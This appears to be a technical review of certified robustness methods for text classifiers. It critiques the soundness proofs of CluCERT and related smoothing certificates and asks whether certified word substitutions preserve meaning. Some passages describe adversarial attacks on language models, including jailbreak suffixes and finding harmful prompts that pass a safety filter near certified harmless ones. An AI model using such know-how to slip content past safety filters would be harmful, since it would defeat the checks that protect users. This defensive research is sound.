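This substitution can certify too many words. Take the 20-word text with two visible words per copy, and suppose that four of the words are strongly positive. A copy shows at least one of the four with probability 0.368, and the base classifier then always votes positive. It also votes positive on 76.3% of the other copies, which brings the total vote share to 0.85. With 0.85 as the overlap factor, the guaranteed share after four changes is

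0.85 − 0.85 × 0.368 = 0.537

so the certificate covers four words. But an attacker who replaces the four positive words might turn every copy that shows one of them. The positive share would then fall to 0.85 − 0.368 = 0.482, and the label would flip. For this attack, the true β is 1.

Zeng and colleagues support the substitution with an experiment. They drew 200 random sets of positions, estimated β for each from 10,000 random masks, and compared the average β with the vote share. The two were almost identical on AG News and SST-2 at every masking rate they show.

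The experiment could hardly have had a different result. Every copy shows the same number of words, so a random set of d positions overlaps each copy with the same probability, Δ. The average β over all possible sets therefore equals the vote share, however fragile the classifier is. In the example, the average over all 4,845 sets of four positions is 0.85, but an attacker would choose the set for which β is 1.

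Zeng and colleagues also write that β is "far less than 1 by its definition", but β is 1 for every set of positions when the vote is unanimous, and the texts with the largest radii have nearly unanimous votes.

A defender could calculate a valid overlap factor by using the worst set of positions instead of the average. For the 20-word text, the defender would label all 190 copies and then, for each set of four positions, count the positive votes among the 120 copies that show none of them. If every count is above 95, the certificate covers four words. If the dissenting votes were spread evenly, each count would be about 102, which is enough. The method can beat the black-box bound because it takes into account which copies voted for the label. Long texts have a very large number of sets, however, and the defender has to allow for sampling error in all of them.

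Chen and colleagues prove that replacing the vote share with a lower value always leaves a valid, though possibly weaker, certificate. But underestimating the overlap factor makes the certificate too strong.

### CluCERT's version of the factor

Wang and colleagues define their factor, γ, differently. For each pair of texts that differ in at most d words, and each mask that leaves a changed word visible, they consider the probability that the two noisy copies get different labels. The factor γ is the highest of these probabilities. Their proof assumes that the same mask always produces the same filled-in copy. If the classifier is also deterministic, each probability is 0 or 1, and so is γ.

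A single pair of texts with different labels makes γ equal to 1. γ could be 0 only if changing a visible word never affected the label, which would make the classifier useless. For any useful deterministic classifier, Theorem 1 in the CluCERT paper therefore gives the ordinary bound without an overlap factor.

The appendix then replaces γ with the vote share, assuming that the classifier's vote is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible. The example with four positive words violates this assumption. Wang and colleagues mention the assumption in the appendix but state their main result as an unconditional guarantee with probability 1 − α.

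With more than two labels, the formula can fail even if the votes are independent. Suppose the top label has 75% of the vote and five others have 5% each. In the 20-word example, changing five words affects 44.7% of the copies. CluCERT requires a lead of more than 2 × 0.75 × 0.447 = 0.67, and the lead is 0.70, so it certifies five words. But if all the affected copies switched to one of the other labels, that label would have 47.5% of the vote and the original winner only 41.4%. The formula limits that label's gain to 0.75 × 0.447, but it can also gain votes from the other four. Without the overlap factor of 0.75, the certificate would cover three words.

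### Looking up the hidden word

The masking proof requires the noisy copies of the original and changed texts to be identical whenever the mask covers all the changed words. CluCERT's formal definition meets this condition because the step that fills the gaps receives only the masked text. The actual method can't work this way because it needs the original word to look up synonyms.

In an example from the paper by Wang and colleagues, the original sentence is about an airline's response to delayed flights, and the noisy copies contain "travel" in place of "flights" and "care" in place of "concern". If an attacker changed "concern" to "contempt", the copies might contain "scorn" instead of "care". The attacker's word therefore influences every copy, either directly or through its synonyms. In the 20-word example, the formula assumes one changed word can affect only 10% of the copies, but it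 could affect all of them.

SelfDenoise and MaskPure avoid this problem because their language models get only the masks and the visible words. When a mask covers every changed word, the model receives the same masked text for the original and changed inputs. Each possible guess therefore has the same probability for both inputs, even if the guesses aren't deterministic.

Synonym lookup can be sound if the certificate covers fewer attacks. Suppose "flights", "journeys" and "trips" share one fixed list of substitutes, and the attacker may only exchange words within that group. The replacement for a hidden word then has the same distribution before and after the attack, and the formula for Δ applies again. SAFER uses shared lists this way. However, the lists must not depend on the rest of the text. CluCERT's similarity threshold breaks this rule because it compares each candidate with the submitted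 sentence, so changing one word can alter the permitted substitutes for another.

### What happens to Δ when a filter discards votes

Filtering causes a problem that would remain even if CluCERT filled the gaps correctly. Suppose again that the vote share is 0.85 in the 20-word example, and that a filter discards exactly the 15% of copies that voted for the other label. The remaining votes are unanimous, but it would be a mistake to put a vote share of 1.0 into the usual formula, which would then allow any Δ below 0.5 and certify five words.

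That calculation forgets that Δ is a fraction of all the copies, including the discarded ones. Suppose the filter applies a fixed rule to each masked copy. The copies then have three possible outcomes: positive, negative or rejected. Before the attack, 85% are positive, none are negative and 15% are rejected. The most damaging attack turns positive copies into negative ones. It can leave the positive share as low as 0.85 − Δ and raise the negative share as high as Δ, so the positive label is safe if

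0.85 − Δ > Δ

or Δ < 0.425. That certifies four words. With five changes, positive could fall to 0.403 and negative could rise to 0.447, so a certificate for five words would be false for some classifiers. Rejected copies can also return as negative votes, but the attacker gains more from turning a positive vote.

| Method of calculation | Δ must be below | Words certified | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
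| No filter, ordinary bound | 0.350 | 3 | yes |
| No filter, vote share as overlap factor | 0.412 | 4 | no |
| Fixed rule for each masked copy | 0.425 | 4 | yes |
| Filtered vote share treated as 1.0 | 0.500 | 5 | no |

By the same reasoning, if a fixed filter keeps a fraction κ of the copies, the winner's lead among those copies must exceed 2Δ/κ. Discarding half of the copies can therefore double the attacker's influence on the rest.

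This rule removes much of the apparent benefit of filtering. In the earlier example, discarding the 30% of copies that are unreadable leaves the sound radius at three words. The classifier's guesses on those copies were evenly split, so the winner's lead is 0.63 of all the copies with or without the filter. Discarding them does raise the vote share from 0.815 to 0.95, but the five-word radius that this share implies is not sound.

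If those copies were repaired well enough to reach the same 0.95, the result would be a sound radius of five, because no copies would be discarded. A fixed filter can increase the radius only if it removes more wrong votes than right ones.

The rule also limits the information that the filter may use. The filter can check whether the visible words make sense together, because the result is the same for the original and changed texts when the mask covers the changes. Comparing each copy with the full submitted text breaks the rule, because an attack changes that text. The ordinary proof therefore does not cover this comparison, which is the most obvious form of semantic validation.

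### When the largest cluster changes

CluCERT's clustering is further from a fixed rule, because whether it keeps a copy depends on all the others. Suppose the noisy copies form two clusters, one with 55% of the copies, all with positive votes, and the other with 45%, all with negative votes. CluCERT keeps the larger cluster, so every remaining vote is positive. With 1,000 copies, 550 remain, and the cautious estimate of the positive share is 0.995. In the 20-word example, this is enough to certify five words.

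Suppose the attacker changes one word, which moves 10% of the copies from the positive cluster to the negative one. The negative cluster now has 55% of the copies, and CluCERT's vote becomes unanimously negative, so the true radius is zero. Without the filter, the original vote share of 55% would have been too low to certify even one word.

Clustering can therefore turn a narrow majority into a unanimous vote and hide how close the classifier was to changing its answer. A valid proof would have to bound how much an attack can change both the choice of cluster and the votes inside it. The CluCERT paper's proof compares individual copies before and after an attack and doesn't mention clusters.

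Filtering can also break an assumption behind the confidence intervals. The Clopper-Pearson method assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same probability of being positive. The kept copies still meet this assumption if the filter is fixed, but not if the filter depends on the sample, because one extra copy can then change which cluster is kept.

Suppose the two clusters are equally likely in the long run. In any sample, one will probably be slightly larger by chance, and the vote CluCERT counts will then be unanimous. A new sample of the same text would produce the opposite label about half the time, even without an attack, yet the interval would put the winner's share above 99%. CluCERT draws separate samples for prediction and certification, so it would reject some of these texts, but about half the time the same cluster would be larger in both samples.

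*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* warns of the same kind of selection bias in setting a threshold, and recommends choosing the threshold with one set of noise samples and testing it with a fresh set. CluCERT could similarly use one set of copies to define a region of similar meanings, then count only the new copies that fall inside it. The interval would then be valid for the original text, but the certificate would still fail if an attacked text led to a different region.

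### Choosing the important words

CluCERT's radius counts changes to the shortened text. Wang and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the guarantee concerns the text's core meaning. But an attacker changes the full text, and one change there can cause several in the shortened text.

For example, suppose a text consists of the words A B C D E F, and the language model keeps the four most important: A C E F. The attacker changes B to a more striking word, X, which pushes F out of the top four. The shortened text is now A X C E. It differs from A C E F in three positions, although the attacker changed only one word. A certificate for two changes to the shortened text wouldn't cover this attack.

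The defender could avoid the problem by masking the full text before shortening each masked copy. The shortening step would then be part of the base classifier, and the ordinary proof would cover it. This would be slower, because the language model would have to rate the words in every copy.

Another option is to keep or drop each word according to a fixed list. Replacing a word in the full text would then cause at most one insertion, deletion or replacement in the shortened text. An edit-distance certificate for the shortened text, such as one from CERT-ED, would therefore cover the same number of replacements in the original.

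### What CluCERT's other results prove

Wang and colleagues present their Theorem 2 as proof that clustering increases the certified radius. The theorem assumes that clustering raises the top label's vote share by at least ε and lowers every other label's share by at least ε. It compares the new shares with the same threshold as before, 2γΔ. A proof would need to establish both that the votes improve and that the threshold is still valid, but the theorem assumes both.

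The first assumption can't hold literally on GSM8K. The labels there are numbers, and most numbers receive no votes, so their shares can't fall.

The theorem also claims that the radius always increases, which is impossible for a small improvement because the radius is a whole number. In the 20-word example, raising the vote share from 0.85 to 0.855 changes nothing, since a fourth word requires more than 0.868. The formula at the end of the proof gives the same answer. It calculates the number of extra words as

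(n − s/2)(δ + 2ε) / (2γs), rounded down

where n is the length of the text, s is the number of visible words and δ is the lead left over after meeting the original threshold. With n = 20, s = 2, γ = 1, δ = 0.132 and ε = 0.005, this is 0.67, which rounds down to zero. The proof overlooks the rounding and concludes that any positive number increases the radius.

According to Lemma 1, votes within a tight cluster vary little. The lemma assumes that, for some constant L, two copies whose embeddings are at most ρ apart get the same label with probability at least 1 − Lρ. If the classifier is deterministic, this probability is either 0 or 1, so any two copies less than 1/L apart must get the same label. That is close to assuming that the classifier is robust.

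The paper's opening example suggests that L may have to be large. Replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" changes a language model's label from positive to mixed, although the two sentences have similar meanings. If their embeddings were 0.05 apart, L would have to be at least 20. For a cluster 0.1 across, the lemma would then limit the variance to 2, which is uninformative because the variance of a yes-or-no vote cannot exceed 0.25. Even if the variance were low, the copies in the cluster could mostly agree on the wrong label.

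A faulty certificate looks the same as a valid one until someone finds a counterexample. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler and colleagues (2025) found an error in an earlier program by Leino and colleagues, which certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius. An attacker with access to the model could search for inputs that triggered the error, and Tobler and colleagues found some for models trained on three image datasets. A simple test for text would be to attack certified texts within their certified radius and record how often the label changes. If it changed more often than the stated error rate allows, the certificates would be wrong.

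### Designs that stay sound

Random masking remains sound if the defender treats everything that happens to a masked copy as part of the base classifier. This can include filling the gaps, correcting the grammar, shortening the text or rejecting copies that make no sense. Each step may use only the masked copy, not the other copies, the hidden words or the submitted text. Rejected copies count as a separate outcome, as in the calculation with the fixed filter.

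A defender can also use a rule that looks at several copies together, provided that the proof covers what the rule does after an attack. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for images in which an attacker controls one patch. It uses a set of masks such that at least one covers the patch wherever it is. It classifies the image under each mask and returns the label if all the answers agree. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds each of the other masks to it, one at a time. If a minority answer stays the same under all of these second masks, the method returns that answer. If none does, it returns the majority answer.

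The certificate requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. On the attacked image, one mask hides the patch, so the classifier receives the same input as it would from the clean image under that mask. It outputs the correct label, which means the first round can't be unanimous for a wrong one. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the second round, while a wrong minority label fails because one of the second masks hides the patch.

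The same argument would work for one changed word in a text. A 20-word text has 20 copies with one hidden word and 190 with two. If the base classifier labels all 210 correctly, no single replacement can change the final answer. Each copy keeps at least 18 of the 20 words, whereas a majority vote over masked copies requires hiding more than half of the text. But one wrong answer prevents certification, so the method could not certify a review whose sentiment depends on a single word. The number of copies also rises quickly, to 6,175 for two changes.

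### Certificates with a stated error rate

Some applications can tolerate occasional false certificates if the developer knows how common they are. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* introduces ProxC, which replaces a computationally intensive certificate with a test that needs little computation, and limits how often the test accepts a text whose label an attacker has changed.

The developer runs a sound certificate on each of a few hundred unlabelled examples. Examples that pass can't be approved falsely, so only the others count as potential errors. The developer then adds noise to each example once and checks the model's score for the predicted label. The quick test approves an input if this score is above a threshold, and the developer sets the threshold high enough that uncertified examples are rarely approved. The permitted rate of such approvals is lower than the final target,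 to allow for an attacker who tries to raise the score.

In use, the system chooses a label by voting on about 50 noisy copies of the input and uses one more copy to decide whether to approve that label. On ImageNet, this took 51 runs of the model per image instead of 2,000.

The guarantee is an average over future inputs, so with a target of 5%, an attacker can cause false approvals on at most 5% of them on average. An ordinary smoothing certificate limits the chance of error for each text separately, but under ProxC the test might falsely approve a particular text every time, as long as such texts are rare. The error rate can also exceed 5% for an uncommon class, or if the inputs stop resembling the examples used to set the threshold.

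The paper tests ProxC on AG News, with CERT-ED as the sound certificate. The low-compute test covers only insertions. The table shows the percentage of texts that pass under each method and the low-compute test's measured error rate.

| Tokens inserted | CERT-ED | Cheap test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% |

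The error rate is a share of all texts, so it is easy to misread when the test approves very few. For five insertions, the test approves 4.5% of texts and the error rate is 3.3%, so errors could account for almost three-quarters of the approvals. That share is probably too high, because the error rate seems to count every approved text that CERT-ED didn't certify, and some of those may be robust. For one insertion, the same calculation gives about 6% of approvals.

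ProxC can't make CluCERT's certificates valid, because ProxC's main version needs a sound certificate to set its threshold. If that certificate wrongly approved fragile texts, the developer would count them as safe and set the threshold too low. A meaning score could still serve as the quick test if it used only the noisy copy. A poor score would mean fewer approvals, but the limit on errors would still hold.

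## Do certified word changes preserve meaning?

CluCERT checks the meaning of the noisy copies but not of the texts that the certificate covers, some of which mean something quite different from the original. For example, "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" is praise for a film. If a classifier labels it positive and has a certificate for any one-word replacement, it must also label "A worthless way to spend two hours" positive. As with "ruined" in place of "intact", the proof would be valid but would guarantee a wrong label.

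### The ceiling on a useful radius

Let d* be the smallest number of word changes that turns a text into one with a different true label. A certificate is useful only up to a radius of d* − 1. For the "worthwhile" sentence, d* is 1, so the largest useful radius is zero. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the same quantity for images and ignores changes that leave an input with no true label. In text, that would exclude gibberish such as "A blorp way to spend two hours".

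The distance between two texts with different labels also limits the sum of their certified radii. Suppose the texts differ in three words and the classifier labels both correctly. If the first had a radius of two and the second a radius of one, changing two of those words in the first to match the second would produce a text covered by both certificates, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. The two radii can therefore add up to at most two.

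With random masking, a certificate forces the error. The "worthwhile" sentence has seven words, so if each copy shows two of them, there are 21 possible copies. The mask covers "worthwhile" in 15 of these, and the "worthless" sentence produces the same 15 copies. A one-word certificate requires at least 17 positive votes out of 21, and at least 11 of those must come from the shared copies. Those 11 votes are a majority, so the "worthless" sentence is also classified as positive, however the base classifier labels the six copies that show "worthless".

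Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive invariance, meaning that the model's output stays the same despite a change that matters. They demonstrated it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a model that another team had certified. For 87% of the test images, the proof guaranteed that the model would give the correct digit even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 images by computer within that limit and asked people to label the results. The model kept the original label on 96% of the images, but its labels matched the people's on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand, its labels matched the people's on 12%.

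A second experiment limited the number of changed pixels, which is closer to counting words. People agreed on a new label for 55 of 100 altered images, and the median change among those 55 was 25 pixels. An undefended network gave the new label for 80% of the images whose digit had changed, while five networks designed to be robust gave it for 27% to 58%. In Levine and Feizi's experiment, the median certified radius was eight pixels and the attack needed a median of 31. Comparing the two experiments is rough because the images differ, but a certificate for 31 pixels would probably have covered changes that turn many of the digits into different ones.

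Ordinary test accuracy rarely reveals the problem. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model can fit its training data and still be too invariant if the data contain no closely matched examples with different labels. A collection of film reviews is unlikely to include both the "worthwhile" and the "worthless" sentence. Certified accuracy doesn't reveal it either, because a text counts as a success no matter how far its radius extends past the ceiling.

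People can estimate the ceiling for text by looking for the smallest edit that changes the label. Kaushik and colleagues (2019), cited by Tramèr and colleagues, asked annotators to make such minimal edits. Each edit gives an upper limit on d*, since a shorter one might exist. Chen and colleagues' annotated Human Bound for harmful prompts, about two words on average, is also an estimate of the ceiling. The ceiling is often very low for sentences like those in SST-2, so even the radius of only one or two words that random masking achieves there can be too large.

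### A condition that the proof never uses

Zeng and colleagues require an attack to preserve meaning. They count an altered text x′ as an adversarial example only if κ(x, x′) ≤ ε, where κ scores how much the change affects the text and ε is a limit. They add that people should make the final judgement, and that a text doesn't count if annotators give it a new label or can't decide on one. The "worthless" sentence is therefore not an attack under their definition.

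Their main theorem repeats this condition, but the bound is βΔ, and neither β nor Δ depends on κ or on the replacement words. The theorem would therefore hold without the condition, and a stricter limit on meaning would not increase the radius.

To gain from a limit on meaning, the proof has to use information about which words can replace which. Synonym lists provide this information.

### How researchers build synonym lists

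Jia and colleagues took their lists from a genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Each list contains a word's eight nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, excluding any beyond a set distance. Counter-fitting matters because ordinary embeddings reflect the contexts in which words appear, which are similar for opposites. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *The King is Naked*, note that "good" and "bad" are often close together for this reason.

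The original attack updated its lists of allowed replacements after every change, so it could replace a word with a neighbour, then with a neighbour of that neighbour, and drift away from the original meaning. One change could also allow or rule out changes elsewhere, which made the perturbation set hard to define. Jia and colleagues built the lists once from the original sentence and allowed one replacement per word.

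Their lists can be too short, and they can also include words that change the meaning. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 24,389 have no neighbours, so the certificate doesn't cover changes to almost half the vocabulary. Yet one of their examples of the method replaces "best" with "better", which weakens the praise.

WordNet, the dictionary database, lists real synonyms, but it lists them for every sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion, and "commend" is a fair substitute. WordNet also lists "urge" and "advocate", which belong to another sense of "recommend". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS, the attack based on WordNet, had made in news items. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were synonyms in a different sense.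 Most of the rest were other forms of the same word.

Neighbour lists contained even fewer synonyms. For words that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from each of two common sources and compared them with WordNet. The figures below are averages per list.

| Type of candidate | Counter-fitted neighbours | BERT's guesses for a masked word |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym in the right sense | 0.22 | 0.08 |
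| Synonym in another sense | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Opposite | 0 | 0.06 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 | 0.57 |
| Anything else | 27.22 | 28.93 |

These figures probably make the lists look worse than they are. WordNet doesn't record every acceptable substitute, and nobody rated the words in the last row. Jia and colleagues also kept at most eight neighbours rather than 30, and the nearest neighbours are more likely to be suitable.

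Researchers use automatic filters to remove bad candidates. A language model can reject a word that makes the sentence improbable, but "A worthless way to spend two hours" is fluent. Embedding similarity is better at rejecting opposites. Chiang and Lee tested it with a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Similarity between counter-fitted embeddings scored 0.98 at distinguishing synonyms that fit the word's sense in the sentence from opposites, but 0.63 at distinguishing them from synonyms of the word's other senses.

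Comparing whole sentences was less effective. Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in each news item and compared the text around the changes with the original using the Universal Sentence Encoder, which represents a passage as a vector. Replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when the replacements were random common words, the score usually stayed above 0.80, and many attacks use a threshold of about 0.85 or lower. Other sentence encoders gave similar results. CluCERT's filters also depend on sentence similarity, so they might accept "worthless".

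*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* reports the more encouraging result that people were more likely to accept replacements with higher similarity scores. This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's finding because the study mixed all kinds of replacement, including unrelated words, which embedding similarity can identify easily. Chiang and Lee separated the types and found that the difficult cases are words that are closely related but wrong in the context.

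### Why acceptable words can fail together

Word substitutions that are each reasonable can still produce an unreasonable text when combined. One attack that Jia and colleagues describe changed 15 words in a review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". A reader might accept each replacement alone, but together they change the tone. A certificate that allows every word to change also covers the combination in which small shifts in the same direction add up the most.

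*BERT is Robust!* gives a simple estimate of this effect. If a single replacement preserves the meaning with probability p, and replacements are independent, then i replacements all preserve it with probability pⁱ. The estimate for a whole attack averages this over the number of words the attack changes:

P(valid) ≈ Σᵢ P(i words changed) × pⁱ

To estimate p, the study asked crowd workers to rate 100 replacements from each of four attacks, shown with a few words of context. The workers used a seven-point scale to say whether they agreed that each change preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements received an average rating of at least "somewhat agree". At that rate, three replacements would all reach that threshold only 1.4% of the time. Taking into account how many words the attacks actually changed, the study estimates that about 4% of successful TextFooler attacks preserve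 the meaning, compared with between 1% and 4% for the other three attacks.

These percentages are approximate because replacements in one sentence are not independent. According to the study, they are probably too high, because a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept them. Even for a good list, where each replacement is acceptable with probability 95%, the same calculation gives only a 36% chance that twenty replacements are all acceptable.

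### What readers made of the altered texts

Readers' judgments of whether word changes preserve meaning depend heavily on the question they are asked. Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, asked two native speakers whether each altered sentence was similar to the original, dissimilar or ambiguous. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, object that readers may call two sentences similar because most of the words are the same. They instead asked readers whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed an average of 4 as the standard. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those of the genetic attack 2.70. In one example, TextFooler changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

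Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity thresholds that matched people's judgements. They raised TextFooler's minimum word similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum sentence similarity at 0.98 and added a grammar checker. Readers now rated the texts about 4 on average, but the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

A defender could use the same thresholds to define a much smaller perturbation set, which should be easier to certify. But *BERT is Robust!* reports that thresholds this high also exclude many replacements that people accept. Attacks that pass the thresholds can still reveal real weaknesses. For example, BERT labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative, but switched to positive when "films" replaced "film".

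A classifier can be right to keep its label even if the meaning has changed. "Good" is weaker than "excellent", but both are positive. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, therefore asked 378 people to label altered and unaltered texts. They ran nine attacks on models trained on three collections of film and service reviews, using texts of up to 50 words. The participants gave 71.9% of the altered texts the original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered texts, so some of the disagreement would have occurred without an attack.

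The next table shows these labels alongside the ratings from *BERT is Robust!* for single replacements in context. FGA is the faster version of the genetic attack that Jia and colleagues used.

| Attack | Source of replacements | Altered texts given the original label | Single replacements accepted as preserving meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | counter-fitted neighbours | 85.9% | 24% |
| FGA | counter-fitted neighbours | 84.2% | not tested |
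| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's predictions | 71.1% | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's predictions | 55.4% | 3% |

The four attacks tested in both studies rank in the same order, but far more texts keep their label than their exact meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that readers judged meaning to be less well preserved when an attack had changed more words, but found no correlation between the number of changes and the share of correct labels. The estimate of 1% to 4% is therefore weak evidence of how often a label-preserving certificate would be wrong.

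The FGA result is the most relevant to the lists of Jia and colleagues. It did not differ significantly from the result for unaltered texts, which suggests that restricted lists usually preserve sentiment. However, the attack could change at most 20% of the words, while the certificate allows every listed word to change.

All these studies also looked only at successful attacks, which are not a random sample of the perturbation set. An accurate classifier may change its label because the true label has changed, so attacks may find such texts more often than random sampling would. The percentages therefore don't measure what share of a perturbation set has a different true label. But a certificate covers the whole set, so one such text is enough to put the radius above the ceiling.

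### The case for covering more than synonyms

An attacker doesn't have to keep to a synonym list. A synonym certificate for "worthwhile" is unlikely to cover "w0rthwhile", with a zero, although a reader would understand it. A certificate for every possible replacement does cover it, but it also covers "worthless".

The harm from certifying past the ceiling depends on the label. If a filter certifies a harmful prompt past the ceiling, some nearby harmless prompt will set off a false alarm, which is a nuisance. Certifying a harmless prompt that far is worse, because a nearby harmful prompt will get through, and an attacker could look for it by starting from the harmless one. A developer can avoid the worse outcome by certifying only the harmful label, as Chen and colleagues do.

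The value of certifying suspicious-looking texts also depends on the attacker's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news or phishing has to convince a person after it has passed the filter. Their participants suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Against attacks that must convince a reader, covering texts that would fool no one gains little. Morris and colleagues give an example where suspicion doesn't matter, since people who download a pirated document know that somebody has altered it and don't mind.

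Even a certificate for every word replacement doesn't cover many harmless rewordings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that a classifier might be robust when "film" replaces "movie" in "the movie was good" and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing models against linguistic rules instead of lists of words. A rule generates new texts, a person or an ideal judge confirms their correct labels, and the model passes if its accuracy on them falls below its usual accuracy by no more than a small margin. One of their rules negates the sentence, which changes the correct label, so a model whose predictions stay the same fails. Such a test can detect excessive invariance, but it measures average performance and doesn't guarantee that the model labels any particular text correctly.

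### Weighting changes by meaning

A certificate can treat some replacements as smaller than others. SAFER already does this, but only for words on its lists. If two words have noise lists that overlap almost completely, swapping them can change the vote only slightly.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML 2026) proposes DCRS, a method for language models that generate text. DCRS combines a random selection of tokens with Gaussian noise, which shifts each coordinate of an embedding by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. The certificate depends on how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. Distance matters because after a small move, the noisy versions of the old and new embeddings still largely overlap, so the model's answers can't change much. A certificate that only counted changed tokens would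 treat replacing "worthwhile" with "valuable" the same as replacing it with "worthless".

DCRS is designed to protect against jailbreaks, including those that add a suffix to the prompt. It pads the prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so that an added suffix replaces padding, and certifies against any suffix that fits within that length.

Cheng and colleagues object that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens, because you can't add 0.3 to a word. DCRS avoids this by adding the noise to embeddings, which requires access to the model's internals. Its weights also match meaning only as well as the embeddings do. If the embedding of "worthless" is closer to that of "worthwhile" than the embedding of "valuable" is, the certificate will count replacing "worthwhile" with "worthless" as a smaller change than replacing it with "valuable", even though "worthless" reverses the meaning.

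Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple distance can solve this completely. If a distance always placed texts with the same label closer together than texts with different labels, a developer could take one example of each label and classify any new text without error by finding the nearest example. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. An imperfect distance can still help if it rarely treats a change of label as a small change. A developer could check this by measuring pairs such as "worthwhile" and "worthless" before relying on the distance.

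## Do verified embedding regions contain the right sentences?

How well an embedding reflects meaning matters even more when a certificate covers a region of embedding space instead of a list of texts. Some researchers verify sentence classifiers this way. A language model turns each sentence into a single vector, and a small neural network uses that vector to choose a label. The researchers draw a region around the vector, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives every point in the region the same label.

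The proof covers only the small network, not the language model. Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023) explain in *ANTONIO* that even the basic version of BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is too large for the verifiers they considered. Nobody has shown how far replacing one word can move a sentence's vector, so the result isn't a certified radius in words.

The proof covers infinitely many points, but very few are vectors of real sentences. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch the embedding gap in *NLP verification*. They also use the term for embeddings that place sentences with different meanings close together. Boxes around single-word synonyms similarly include corners that correspond to no word.

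### Too small or too large

A region can be so small that it contains no real sentence except the original. Proving that the label holds throughout that region then gives no more practical assurance than running the classifier on the original sentence. The ANTONIO paper calls such a proof "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless".

A larger region can contain sentences that need a different label. In one example, a chatbot must admit to being a machine when a user asks, as in "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One of Vicuna's rephrasings of this was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If a verified region contains the vectors for both sentences, the proof guarantees that the classifier mislabels the second.

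As with certificates for harmful prompts, a false alarm does less harm than a missed case. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify regions only for the inputs their filter has to catch, which are questions about the chatbot's identity and requests for medical advice.

### Building a region from sentences

Their method draws each region around several versions of a sentence:

1. Generate variants of each sentence. Character changes insert, delete, replace, swap or repeat a letter, as in "Are you a robt?". Word changes delete, repeat or reorder words, add a negation, or alter a verb's tense or number. For whole-sentence changes, they use Polyjuice, a model that rewrites sentences, or ask Vicuna for five rephrasings.
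2. Turn the original and its variants into vectors. Sentence-BERT produces 384 coordinates, which a standard method reduces to 30.
3. Draw a box around the vectors, as Jia and colleagues did for single words and their substitutes.
4. Train the classifier on damaging points inside the boxes. The training program starts from a point, moves it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, and brings it back if it leaves the box. The classifier then learns to label that point correctly.
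5. Run a verifier on each box.

For example, "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" and six word-level variants give seven points and one box.

Before drawing the boxes, the team rotates the data so that the axes follow the directions in which the vectors vary most. This can remove a lot of empty space from the boxes. If two points are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the upright box around them has an area of 1. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both points lie on one axis and the box shrinks to a line with no area.

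Casadio and colleagues regard the convex hull as the ideal shape but find that it takes too much computation in many dimensions. The hull could also be too small to include new sentences. Seven points span at most six dimensions, so their hull is flat in a 30-dimensional space, and a new sentence's vector would almost never lie exactly in it. A box has empty corners that make it harder to verify, but they could also contain the vectors of sentences that nobody has generated.

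They also tried larger boxes around many sentences of the same class. If a box contains a sentence of the wrong class, their program moves one wall inward to exclude it, choosing the wall that cuts off the fewest sentences of the right class. Another option is to divide the sentences into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.

### Three measures

Suppose there are l regions, S₁ to S_l. Verifiability is the share for which the verifier proves the intended label:

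verifiability = (number of regions proven) / l

Generalisability is the share of test sentences that fall inside at least one region. If T is the set of their vectors, then

generalisability = |T ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |T|

The test sentences should have the same label as the regions. Embedding error uses a set U of vectors from sentences with a different label, and measures the share of regions that contain at least one of them:

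embedding error = (number of regions Sᵢ for which Sᵢ ∩ U is not empty) / l

An early draft of the paper called this third measure falsifiability.

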